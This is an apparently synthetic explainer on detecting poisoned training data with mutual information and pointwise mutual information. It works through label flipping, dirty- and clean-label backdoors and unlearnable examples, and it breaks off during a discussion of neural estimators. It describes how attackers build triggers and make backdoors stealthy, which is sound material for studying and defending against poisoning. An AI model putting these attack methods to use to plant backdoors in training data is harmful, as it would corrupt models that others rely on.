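# Detecting poisoned training data with mutual information

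## Poisoned training data and the measurement of dependence

A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the objects they show or emails marked as spam or not spam. In data poisoning, an attacker alters or inserts training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Many of these poisoned examples have an abnormal relation between content and label, as when a picture of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit". Mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A defender can therefore try to measure the dependence between inputs and labels, or between labels and a neural network's internal features, and look for examples where that dependence is abnormal. Few published detectors estimate mutual information explicitly, and the evidence for those that do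 is limited. More methods look for the same abnormality in other ways.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why deep networks are vulnerable to data poisoning. The first is that their training data come from web scraping, open datasets and outside vendors, in amounts too large to check item by item. The second is that the networks have enough capacity to memorise a few strange examples without getting noticeably worse at the ordinary ones.

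### What the defender has and lacks

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) state the standard problem mathematically in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*. The attacker picks a subset of a clean dataset of pairs (x, y), uses a function g to add a trigger to each chosen input, and gives each altered input a target label. The trigger is the pattern that will later set off the misbehaviour. The attacker then replaces the original pairs with the altered ones and releases the whole dataset. The poisoning rate is the share of pairs altered. Zhang and colleagues use 5% by default and count rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% as weak attacks. In a training set of 50,000 images, 5% is 2,500 poisoned examples and 0.1% is 50.

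The defender sees every input and label in the released dataset but does not know the trigger, the function g or the poisoning rate. The defender usually does not know the target class either, or whether an attack took place. Zhang and colleagues do assume that the defender has a few clean examples from the same distribution to use as a reference. Without them, the defender can judge what is normal only from the suspect dataset itself. The defender can also train a throwaway network on the suspect data and study how it processes each example.

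A detector gives each example a score and flags those on the wrong side of a threshold. The defender then has a person inspect the flagged examples or removes them from the training set. Because the poisoning rate is unknown, there is no obvious place to set the threshold. Verified clean examples also help with this, since a defender who has 200 of them can choose a threshold that flags two and expect to lose about 1% of the clean data.

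A suspicious score does not prove an attack, because a method that looks for labels that don't fit will find honest mistakes as well as malicious changes. *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Yang and Weng, 2025) cites estimates of wrong labels in real image datasets that range from 8.0% in ANIMAL-10N to 38.5% in Clothing1M, and ordinary annotation error is enough to explain these figures.

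The set-up also assumes that the defender has the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, describes a threat model in which a customer outsources the training and gets back only the trained weights, so the customer has no training data to check for poisoning.

### Four kinds of poisoning

The simplest attack is label flipping, which gives an input the wrong label without changing the input itself. Yang and Weng simulated it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, by changing 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels to randomly chosen wrong classes. A clear image of a 7 might then be labelled as a 3. Attackers can also choose labels to do the most damage, and Zhao and colleagues describe methods that optimise this choice. They also list FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels, so label flipping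 can have a specific aim.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model output the attacker's target label whenever the trigger is present. In a dirty-label backdoor, the triggered training examples carry a wrong label. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that classified stop signs with a yellow Post-it note on them as speed limit signs, mainly by adding triggered images with false labels to the training set. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so a customer who tested the model on held-out photographs would not notice the backdoor. We can split an input X into its ordinary content S (the stop sign) and a variable B that equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The backdoor is then a rule that depends on B and not on S.

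*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that an attacker needs access to the labelling process to give poisoned images wrong labels, and that a person looking through those images would probably notice. A later survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), reports that these "dirty-label" poisons are often the easiest family for automatic filters to detect as well.

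In a clean-label backdoor attack, the label on each poisoned example still fits its content. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) showed how to make one work. Suppose the target class is "dog". The attacker takes correctly labelled pictures of dogs and alters each one slightly, so that a network has difficulty recognising the dog but a human can still see it. The attacker then stamps the trigger on each picture. Because the trigger is easier to learn from than the altered dog, the network learns to rely on it during training. Later, the network classifies a picture of a lorry with the same stamp as "dog".

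Clean-label attacks are stealthy, but *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), summarizing the earlier literature, says they need a higher poisoning rate and succeed less often. That seems right as a rough average, though there are exceptions. In *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack worked with poisons that made up 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a set of 50,000 divided equally into ten classes. In a variant for text, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* calls a no-overlap attack, the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words, yet the trained model responds to the trigger at test time. Searching the training set for a word that occurs too reliably with one label can't detect this attack.

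The remaining kind of poisoning covers the whole dataset. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to every training input, keeping its size below a fixed bound ε so that the change is hard to see, and leaves the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result does badly on normal test images. Such data are called unlearnable examples, and people who don't want strangers to train on their photographs might use them. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) studies them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attributes the damage to a loss of mutual information between the clean and the perturbed features. Because every example is poisoned, a defender has no clean majority to compare the bad ones with.

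### Entropy and mutual information on a hundred emails

The definitions are easiest to follow with a small table that sorts 100 emails by whether they contain the word "prize" and whether they are spam. The counts are invented.

| | Spam | Not spam | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains "prize" | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Does not | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Let X record whether the word is there and let Y be the label. The entropy of Y is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the email:

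H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains entropy as average surprise, where the surprise of an outcome with probability p is log(1/p), which is large for rare events and zero for certain ones. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. Here H(Y) is 0.673 nats, slightly below the two-class maximum of log 2 = 0.693 nats, which an even split would give.

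Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once X is known:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X=x)

Among the 30 emails with the word, 80% are spam, and the entropy of that split is 0.500. Among the other 70 it is 0.538. Weighted by 0.3 and 0.7, these give H(Y|X) = 0.526. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 0.673 − 0.526 = 0.147 nats

So the word removes slightly more than a fifth of the uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is symmetric, so the label removes the same absolute amount of uncertainty about the word.

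Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, applies the same comparison to a single pair of values:

PMI(x,y) = log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

If the word and the label were independent, we would expect 30% × 40% of the 100 emails, or 12, to contain the word and be spam. There are 24, twice as many, so the PMI between the word and the spam label is log 2. We would also expect 18 emails to contain the word and not be spam. There are 6, a third as many, so the PMI between the word and the non-spam label is log(1/3).

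| PMI in nats | Spam | Not spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains "prize" | +0.693 | −1.099 |
| Does not | −0.560 | +0.251 |

Two of the four values are negative. Weighting each value by the share of emails in its cell gives an average of 0.166 − 0.066 − 0.090 + 0.136, which is 0.147 after rounding, the mutual information again. This average can never fall below zero. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) shows this by writing mutual information as a divergence, a kind of one-way distance, between the actual joint distribution and the one that independence would produce. A shorter argument uses the fact that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The ratio p(x)p(y)/p(x,y), the inverse of the one inside the PMI, has an average equal to the sum of p(x)p(y) over the pairs that occur. That sum is at most 1, so the average of the ratio's logarithm is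 at most 0. Mutual information is the negative of that average, so it is at least 0, with equality only if X and Y are independent. Pairs with negative PMI are rarer than they would be under independence, so they never get enough weight to make the average negative.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when a third variable Z is already known. Suppose 40 of the emails come from unknown senders and 60 from people in the address book. All 30 emails with "prize" come from unknown senders, and 24 of those are spam. Of the 10 other emails from unknown senders, 8 are spam, so the spam rate among unknown senders is 80% with or without the word. Emails from known senders never contain it. Once the sender's status is known, the word gives no further information about whether an email is spam, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0 although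 I(X;Y) was 0.147.

Conditioning can also increase mutual information, as Chodrow notes. Two independent fair coin tosses have zero mutual information, but given whether they match, each toss determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is log 2. For backdoors, the relevant quantity is I(B;Y|S), the information that the trigger B gives about the label Y beyond what the content S already gives.

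Mutual information also obeys a chain rule: I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z). In the example, the sender's status provides 0.237 nats of information about the label, and the word adds 0 once the status is known, so together they provide 0.237 nats.

### Two inequalities

The data processing inequality says that processing a variable cannot increase what it tells about something else. Formally, if T depends on Y only through X, which one writes Y → X → T, then

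I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof expands I(Y;X,T) with the chain rule in both orders. One expansion gives I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X), whose last term is zero by assumption. The other gives I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T), whose last term is at least zero, so I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The inequality also holds for the emails, where the word relates to the label only through the sender's status and 0.147 is less than 0.237. This limits the many detectors that use a hidden layer's representation T instead of the raw input, because they cannot recover evidence the network discarded before that layer.

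Fano's inequality connects information with error. Let Ŷ be a guess at Y from a set of K classes, let P be the probability that the guess is wrong, and let H₂(P) be the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. Then

H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ H₂(P) + P log(K − 1)

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the inequality intuitively by splitting the uncertainty that remains after the guess into two parts. The first is whether the guess was right, which has entropy H₂(P). The second is which of the K − 1 other classes is the true one, and it arises only when the guess was wrong, a fraction P of the time.

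For the emails, the natural rule is to guess "spam" exactly when the word is present, which gets 6 + 16 = 22 out of 100 wrong. By Fano's inequality, any rule that sees only the word has an error rate of at least just under 22%, so there is almost no room for improvement. With K equally common classes, the inequality gives a simpler bound on the error rate, P ≥ 1 − (I(Y;Ŷ) + log 2)/log K. For ten classes and one nat of information, the error rate must be at least 26%. Scarlett and Cevher warn that this simpler form is useless for two classes, where the bound is never above zero, and detection is a two-class problem because each example is either poisoned or clean. The full form still applies, and it limits every detector. If a score carries little information about which examples are poisoned, no choice of threshold will make up for it.

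### Why a single example needs its own score

Mutual information is a property of a distribution, or of a whole dataset treated as a distribution. If an attacker relabels one of the 24 spam emails containing "prize" as not spam, the mutual information drops from 0.147 to 0.129 nats. A defender would need to know the old value to tell that the dataset had got worse, and even then wouldn't know which email to remove. Yang and Weng likewise say that global mutual information describes the quality of a dataset, and that finding bad examples requires breaking the total down into local contributions. PMI does this, and other scores that assign a number to each example can too.

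The relabelled email now has a PMI of −0.961, down from +0.693 before the attack, so a threshold at zero catches it. The same threshold also flags 22 of the 99 clean emails: the six non-spam emails that contain the word, which have exactly the same score as the relabelled one, and the sixteen spam emails without the word. These false alarms occur because X keeps only one word of each email, and examples with the same X and the same label get the same score. A richer X, such as the full text or the full image, would distinguish them, but then hardly any input would occur twice, and the defender would have to estimate p(y|x) instead of reading it from a table of counts.

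## How each kind of poisoning changes the dependence between input and label

How much an attack changes mutual information depends mostly on how the attacker assigns labels. We can calculate the change exactly for a simple dataset with ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, that are equally common before the attack. Suppose the content S of each image determines its true class. Clean data then have H(Y|X) = 0, so I(X;Y) = H(Y) = log 10 ≈ 2.303 nats. The PMI between each clean image and its label is also log(1/0.1) = log 10.

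This set-up idealises real data in four ways. No image is ambiguous, and the labels contain no mistakes before the attack. The trigger leaves the content intact, so an input separates fully into S and B. The label depends on an image only through its class and the trigger, so all untriggered pictures of horses are treated as the same input. The probabilities are exact, as if the defender had unlimited data and a perfect estimator. The results therefore describe an ideal score, and real scores will differ. They are still useful because an attack that defeats the ideal score will also defeat an estimate of it, unless the estimate's errors happen to help the defender.

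### Random label flips

Suppose the attacker changes each label with probability r and picks the new one at random from the nine wrong classes. An image of a 7 then has the label 7 with probability 1 − r and any particular wrong label with probability r/9. All ten labels stay equally common, so H(Y) is still log 10. Someone who knows the image is still unsure whether the attacker flipped its label. That uncertainty is h(r), where h is binary entropy, the same function as H₂ in Fano's inequality. If the attacker did flip the label, nine wrong labels are equally likely, which adds log 9 in a fraction r of cases. So

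I(X;Y) = log 10 − h(r) − r log 9

In communication theory, the same expression gives the capacity of a q-ary symmetric channel, the most information it can carry per symbol. Such a channel passes on one of q symbols correctly with probability 1 − ε and otherwise outputs one of the other q − 1 at random. Weidmann and Lechner (2009) write the formula in bits, with q in place of ten, in *A Fresh Look at Coding for q-ary Symmetric Channels*.

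The mutual information falls to 1.36 nats at r = 0.2 and to 0.51 at r = 0.5, close to Yang and Weng's MNIST estimates of 1.22 and 0.53. Flipping a fifth of the labels destroys about two fifths of the information because nothing marks which labels are wrong. Deleting a fifth of the labels instead would destroy only a fifth of the information. Weidmann and Lechner note that this difference disappears when the number of symbols is very large.

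The PMI of a correctly labelled image is log(10(1 − r)), and that of a flipped one is log(10r/9).

| Share of labels flipped | I(X;Y), nats | PMI, correct label | PMI, flipped label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | +2.08 | −1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | +1.61 | −0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | +0.69 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold at zero separates all flipped labels from correct ones at any flip rate r below 0.9. At exactly 0.9, every label is equally likely for every image, so correct and flipped labels get the same score. Above 0.9, flipped labels score above zero and correct labels score below it. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 3.58 nats at r = 0.2 to 0.81 nats at r = 0.8, so a real estimator has less room for error at high flip rates.

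These results depend on the flips being random. For a given error rate, random flips destroy as much information as Fano's inequality allows, and more systematic flips destroy less. Suppose the attacker moves a fifth of each class to the next class up, so that some 2s become 3s and some 9s become 0s. Each image now has only two possible labels, and I(X;Y) is log 10 − h(0.2) = 1.80 nats, compared with 1.36 for random flips. A picture of a 2 is labeled 3 with probability 0.2, and a tenth of all images are labeled 3, so the flipped pair has a PMI of log 2, or +0.69. This is below the +2.08 of a correct pair, but a threshold at zero would catch none of the flips. A wrong label gets a negative PMI only if it is rarer for that kind of image than in the dataset as a whole.

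### A backdoor with wrong labels

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a dirty-label backdoor in the main experiments of *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*. The attacker stamps the trigger on 10% of the images in every class and labels all of these images 0. Class 0 then has 19% of the dataset, made up of its own untriggered images (9%) and all the triggered ones (10%). Each of the other classes has 9%.

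The entropy of the trigger, H(B), is h(0.1) = 0.325 nats, which is the most that B could tell us about anything. To find what it tells us about the label, we need the label's entropy with and without knowledge of B. With these class sizes H(Y) is 2.266. If the trigger is present, the label is certainly 0. If it is absent, all ten labels are equally likely and the entropy is log 10. Since the trigger is absent from 90% of images, H(Y|B) = 0.9 × 2.303 = 2.072, and

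I(B;Y) = 2.266 − 2.072 = 0.194 nats

Liu and colleagues calculated the same value and used it to check a neural estimator, which came within 0.4% of it.

The backdoor attack barely changes the total mutual information. Content and trigger together still determine the label, so H(Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y) = H(Y) = 2.266 nats, against 2.303 for the clean data. The drop of 0.037 comes only from the unequal class sizes, which the defender could find by counting labels. The attack mislabels 9% of the dataset, since the triggered images from class 0 keep their correct label. Randomly flipping 9% of the labels would have lowered the mutual information to 1.80, a drop almost fourteen times as large, because a model can't predict random flips from the image, whereas it can predict the backdoor's labels perfectly once it has learned the trigger.

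If the attacker poisons only 1% of each class, I(B;Y) falls to about 0.023 nats and the total changes by 0.0004. These numbers are small because the trigger is rare. When it does occur, it predicts label 0 almost perfectly, with a PMI of log(1/0.109) = 2.22. An attacker wants the trigger to be this predictive. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on trigger design, explains that wrong labels often turn the trigger into a strong shortcut during training. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) recommends, as a design principle, a strong dependence, measured by mutual information, between the backdoor feature and whatever the model is trained to predict.

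That strong dependence is exactly why an ideal PMI score fails. At the 10% rate, the label of a triggered horse is 0 with certainty under the poisoned distribution, and so is the label of an ordinary class-0 image. Both have the same PMI:

log(1/0.19) = 1.66

No threshold can separate the poisoned images in class 0 from the clean ones. Clean images from the other nine classes score log(1/0.09) = 2.41, so a threshold of 2 would flag all of class 0, nearly half of which is clean. Class 0 scores lower only because it is larger, and a class that was large for reasons unrelated to poisoning would also score lower.

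In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that without assumptions about the structure of the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other images as cats when a hat was added. They also cite a finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes a model trained on untampered data more likely to classify them as deer.

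In our ten-class example, the trigger and the natural feature "the content belongs to class 0" are each present in 10% of the images, and each always comes with the label 0. Their joint distributions with the label are therefore identical, and each has 0.194 nats of mutual information with the label. A defender who had only the counts of how often each feature occurs with each label could not tell which feature the attacker had planted.

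### Separating the content from the trigger

The chain rule splits the total into a part from the content and a part that the trigger adds:

I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(B;Y|S)

For class-0 content the label is always 0, so the trigger adds no information about it. For the other 90% of images, the content leaves a 10% chance that the label is 0, which is an uncertainty of 0.325 nats. Knowing whether the trigger is present removes that uncertainty, so I(B;Y|S) = 0.9 × 0.325 = 0.293 nats. The remaining 1.973 nats come from the content. Before the attack, all 2.303 nats came from the content.

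The trigger gives more information about the label when we already know the content (0.293) than when we don't (0.194). This is because a label of 0 could come from either the trigger or class-0 content, and knowing that the picture shows a horse leaves only the trigger.

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, offer a finer division. Their subject is accidental shortcuts, such as the water behind most of the waterbirds in a set of bird photographs. Partial information decomposition splits what two features jointly tell about a label into four parts that are never negative:

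- information unique to one feature
- information unique to the other
- redundant information, which both features provide
- synergistic information, which neither provides alone

The unique information in B is the smallest value of I(B;Y|S) across all joint distributions that preserve the B–Y and S–Y tables. Halder and colleagues propose it as a measure of how misleading a dataset is. In the bird photographs, the unique information in the background was larger than any information in the bird.

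In the ten-class example, the backdoor trigger's unique information is exactly zero. Marking every class-0 image would create a stand-in for the trigger from the content alone, and this stand-in would predict the label just as well. The 0.194 nats are therefore all redundant, and the 0.293 nats are all synergistic. For a dirty-label backdoor, I(B;Y|S) is the more useful measure because it reflects the trigger overriding the content, whereas the unique information only reflects whether the trigger predicts the label better than anything available from the content.

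The split also suggests a way to detect the attack without clean data, which is to score images with a representation that keeps the content but loses the trigger. For a triggered horse, p(Y=0|S) is 0.1, so its PMI becomes log(0.1/0.19) = −0.64, while clean class-0 images stay at +1.66. At a 1% poisoning rate the triggered horse scores −2.39, so in this respect a weaker attack is easier to find. Discarding the trigger helps because the backdoor then looks like ordinary label flipping. The derivation assumes a representation that drops an unknown trigger and keeps everything else, and does not show that a defender can find one.

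### What a clean reference changes

PMI is always relative to a distribution. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, illustrate this with the sentence "That was great!" and a positive label. The pair could come from a set of restaurant reviews or a set of film reviews, and we would expect its pointwise score to differ between them. A defender can use this freedom and score the suspect examples under a clean distribution q:

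PMI(x,y) = log q(y|x) − log q(y)

Suppose q comes from a reference model trained on clean data, which gives the true class a probability of 0.991 and each wrong class 0.001. The trigger was absent from its training data, so the model has no rule linking the trigger to class 0 and still classifies the triggered horse as a horse. With the label 0, that image now has a PMI of log(0.001/0.1) = −4.61, while a clean class-0 image has log(0.991/0.1) = +2.29. Under the poisoned distribution, the two images had the same score. A perfect reference would give the wrong label a probability of zero and therefore a PMI of minus infinity, so the value −4.61 depends on our choice of 0.001.

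A clean reference also helps with label flips. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the scores under the poisoned distribution were only 0.81 nats apart. Under the clean reference q, they are 6.90 nats apart at any flip rate, because the attacker can't influence q.

Turner and colleagues ran a very similar test. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and computed its loss on a training set of 50,000, including 100 poisoned with a dirty-label backdoor. The loss is −log q(y|x), so when classes are equally common, the examples with the highest loss have the lowest PMI. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would usually include one or none. This matches the direction derived above, but about 80 poisoned images were outside those 300. A classifier trained on so few images makes many mistakes of its own, which probably explain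 much of the shortfall.

Even an ideal reference misses the triggered images that belonged to class 0 from the start, because their labels are correct. They make up a tenth of the triggered images, and after the defender removes the others, 10% of class 0 still carries the trigger. The remaining images are probably harmless, since Turner and colleagues found that a plain trigger on correctly labelled images hardly works. When they added one to a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

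The drawback is that the defender needs clean data. *SCR* (2026), which presents a method for detecting backdoored training images, describes access to such data as a common assumption in research on backdoor defences.

### A backdoor with correct labels

Suppose a clean-label attacker stamps the trigger on 25% of class 0, which is 2.5% of the dataset. The trigger's entropy is h(0.025) = 0.117 nats. Once we know the label, we are uncertain about the trigger only within class 0, so H(B|Y) = 0.1 × h(0.25) = 0.056, and

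I(B;Y) = 0.117 − 0.056 = 0.061 nats

The trigger carries information about the label, but the content already fixes the label, so I(B;Y|S) = 0 and all 0.061 nats of that information are redundant. I(X;Y) remains at 2.303, and a poisoned image has the same PMI as every other image, +2.30. Comparison with a clean reference doesn't help, because a picture of a dog labeled "dog" is normal in clean data too. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, describe the equivalent for text, where a poisoned tweet labeled "no hate speech" contains no hate speech.

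A model usually doesn't learn a trigger that adds no information, as the failure of the plain trigger shows. The attack becomes effective when the attacker also makes the content harder to recognise, an effect that Shannon's mutual information doesn't fully capture. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain why using encryption as an example. Encrypting a sentence leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a real model can no longer use that information. They therefore measure usable information, which is defined relative to a family of models.

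Altered pictures of dogs are a mild version of this. Suppose a network assigns the right label a probability of 0.99 on a normal picture of a dog but only 0.2 on an altered one. Using the trigger can then reduce the loss by at most 0.01 nats on the normal picture but by up to 1.61 nats (log 5) on the altered one. The Shannon information I(B;Y|S) is zero in both cases, but the usable information is close to zero only for the normal picture.

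Measurements by Turner and colleagues fit this account. With altered images, 75 poisoned examples per class were enough for an attack success rate above 50% on half the classes, while the plain trigger was ineffective with fewer than 300. During training, the loss on poisoned images with the trigger was similar to the loss on clean images and often much lower. The loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high, so the network had not learned to recognise them by their content.

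The alterations might also expose the attack. If the clean reference is a neural network, it could give the altered dogs' correct label a low probability, because perturbations that the attacker computes on a separate network often mislead other networks too. A real reference may therefore flag some clean-label poisons that an ideal one would pass. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the derivation, which assumes intact content.

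Clean data can also show whether an input itself is unusual, which PMI does not measure because it divides p(x,y) by p(x). In the ten-class example, an input with the trigger has probability zero in clean data, so a defender who compared inputs directly would detect it immediately. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) takes roughly this approach. It proves that no poisoned item is statistically interchangeable with a clean distribution and reports experiments in which a practical test also worked on subtle clean-label attacks. The paper does not establish how much clean data such a test needs.

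Unlearnable examples score like clean-label backdoors. If the perturbation leaves the content recognisable, every example has a PMI of +2.30. If the attacker uses one fixed perturbation per class, the perturbation alone carries the full 2.303 nats of information about the label, all of it redundant with the content. A network may then learn the perturbation and neglect the content.

### The sign of the anomaly

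A defender who removes the examples with the lowest PMI assumes that poison weakens the link between input and label. This holds for random flips, but for a dirty-label backdoor it holds only if the score comes from a clean reference or from a representation without the trigger. When the score comes from a model trained on the poisoned data, the link can look unusually strong. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses this reversal to isolate a small share of the data, such as 1%, with the lowest loss, because it finds that the loss on backdoor examples falls much faster early in training. A low loss means a high p(y|x), so for a given label these examples have the highest PMI under the model, and a filter that discarded only low scores would keep them.

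The defender therefore has to choose a reference distribution and decide whether to look for more or less dependence than it shows, and the right choices depend on the unknown attack. More generally, *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can detect backdoors without some explicit or implicit assumption about the attacker, except when the data can take only very few values.

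The table gives the derived scores in nats, with the clean reference that assigns 0.001 to each wrong class.

| Example | PMI under the poisoned distribution | PMI under a clean reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly flipped label, 20% of labels flipped | −1.50 | −4.61 |
| Correct label in the same dataset | +2.08 | +2.29 |
| Dirty-label backdoor, triggered image from another class, 10% rate | +1.66 | −4.61 |
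| Clean class-0 image in the same dataset | +1.66 | +2.29 |
| Clean-label backdoor, 25% of the target class | +2.30 | +2.29 |
| Clean image in the same dataset | +2.30 | +2.29 |
| Unlearnable example | +2.30 | +2.29 |

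## Estimating mutual information from images and network features

The calculations above used known probabilities, but a defender has only a finite set of images and labels. Counting worked for the emails but fails for images, because almost every image occurs only once. With N distinct images, counting gives each image and each image–label pair a probability of 1/N. The PMI of every pair is then log(1/p(y)), which averages to H(Y). With ten equally common classes, the estimate is 2.303 nats whether the labels are correct or drawn at random, although the true value for random labels is zero.

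Collecting more images doesn't help much. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if each coordinate has a range A and the finest detail of the distribution has size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K samples, where K is the total number of coordinates. If A/a is 10, ten coordinates require far more than ten billion samples, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. An estimator, a procedure that approximates mutual information from a finite sample, therefore has to assume something about the data, such as that nearby points have similar probabilities.

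### Binning

The simplest estimator divides a continuous variable into bins and counts the points in each. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested a version for a continuous x and a discrete label y in which every bin holds n data points. This version replaces each x with its bin b, computes p(b,y), p(b) and p(y) as fractions of the data, and averages log [p(b,y)/(p(b)p(y))] over all points.

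The estimate depends on n, the number of points per bin. It equals H(Y) when each bin holds one point, as with raw counting, and zero when one bin holds all the points. Some n in between gives the correct value, but the defender can't tell which. Ross compared two artificial datasets with 10,000 points each and the same label frequencies. The best n was about 100 when x had a square-wave distribution and about 600 when it was Gaussian.

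Binning also becomes impractical for features with many coordinates, since ten bins for each of 16 coordinates make 10¹⁶ cells. One workaround is to project the features onto single directions and estimate the mutual information there. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* used this method to compare clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 features. The binned estimate was 0.675 for harmless random noise and between 0.497 and 0.640 for nine kinds of unlearnable examples. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend. By the data processing inequality, projecting the features can't increase the mutual information, so these values are useful for comparing datasets but don't measure the full mutual information.

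### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods let the data set the resolution, which is fine where points are dense and coarse where they are sparse. The standard one, from 2004, is the KSG estimator of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*. For each of the N data points, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, counting two points as close only if they are close in both x and y. It then counts how many points lie within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y). The estimate is the average over all points of

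ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n_x + 1) − ψ(n_y + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If x and y are strongly related, few points are close in one without being close in the other, so n_x and n_y are small and the estimate is high. Kraskov and colleagues found numerically that the estimate is zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuation, in every dimension they tried. Yang and Weng use the individual terms as scores for single images.

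This formula needs a distance between labels, and the labels "dog" and "lorry" have no natural distance. Ross's version avoids the problem:

1. Among the N_y examples with the same label as the chosen example, find the k-th nearest in x.
2. Count the examples with any label within that distance, and call the number m.
3. Compute ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m), and average the result over all examples.

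Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and k = 3. If an image's three nearest neighbours all share its label, m is 3 and the image's term is log 10, or 2.30. If its third-nearest neighbour with the same label is the sixth nearest overall, m is 6 and the term falls to 1.52. If labels are unrelated to the images, the third-nearest neighbour with the same label is typically around the thirtieth nearest overall, and the terms average near zero. Since m is never smaller than k, the estimate can't go much above H(Y).

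A large number of coordinates is again the problem. Abdelaleem and colleagues report that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten coordinates in total, while *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 20 for KSG. In the tests in *NMINE* (2026), which rescaled mutual information to a fixed range, KSG increasingly overestimated the true value, and its estimates came close to the maximum for strongly correlated variables with eight dimensions. Yang and Weng therefore first compressed their MNIST images with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode each image in a few numbers.

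The choice of distance also matters for backdoors. A 3-by-3-pixel trigger covers 9 of the 1,024 pixel positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so under ordinary pixel distance it will usually have little effect on which images are neighbours. The estimate would then mostly reflect the images' content, making it a poor measure of I(X;Y) in a backdoored dataset, though it may help a defender who wants to ignore the trigger and find labels that don't fit the content.

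### Neural lower bounds

*MINE* (2018), short for mutual information neural estimation, replaces distances with a trained network called a critic. The critic f takes an input and a label and returns a number. Training uses true pairs from the dataset and shuffled pairs, which combine each input with the label of a randomly chosen example. It adjusts the critic to maximise the right-hand side of the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

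I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[f(x,y)] − log E_shuffled[e^f(x,y)]

With exact averages, the right-hand side cannot exceed the mutual information for any critic. The two are equal when the critic f is the PMI. The first average is then the mutual information, and the second term is zero because e^f equals p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), which averages to 1 over shuffled pairs, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The method therefore produces an estimate of the mutual information for the whole dataset and a critic that approximates the PMI of each pair, up to a constant.

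The problem comes from estimating the second average from a sample. Suppose the critic returns 20 for a kind of pair that makes up one in 50,000 shuffled pairs, and 0 for all others. Because e²⁰ is about 485 million, the rare pairs raise the second term from 0 to about 9.2 nats. A sample of 50,000 shuffled pairs has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate is about 9.2 nats too high. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that MINE has high variance for this kind of reason, and that it is no longer a strict lower bound when the averages are estimated from samples.

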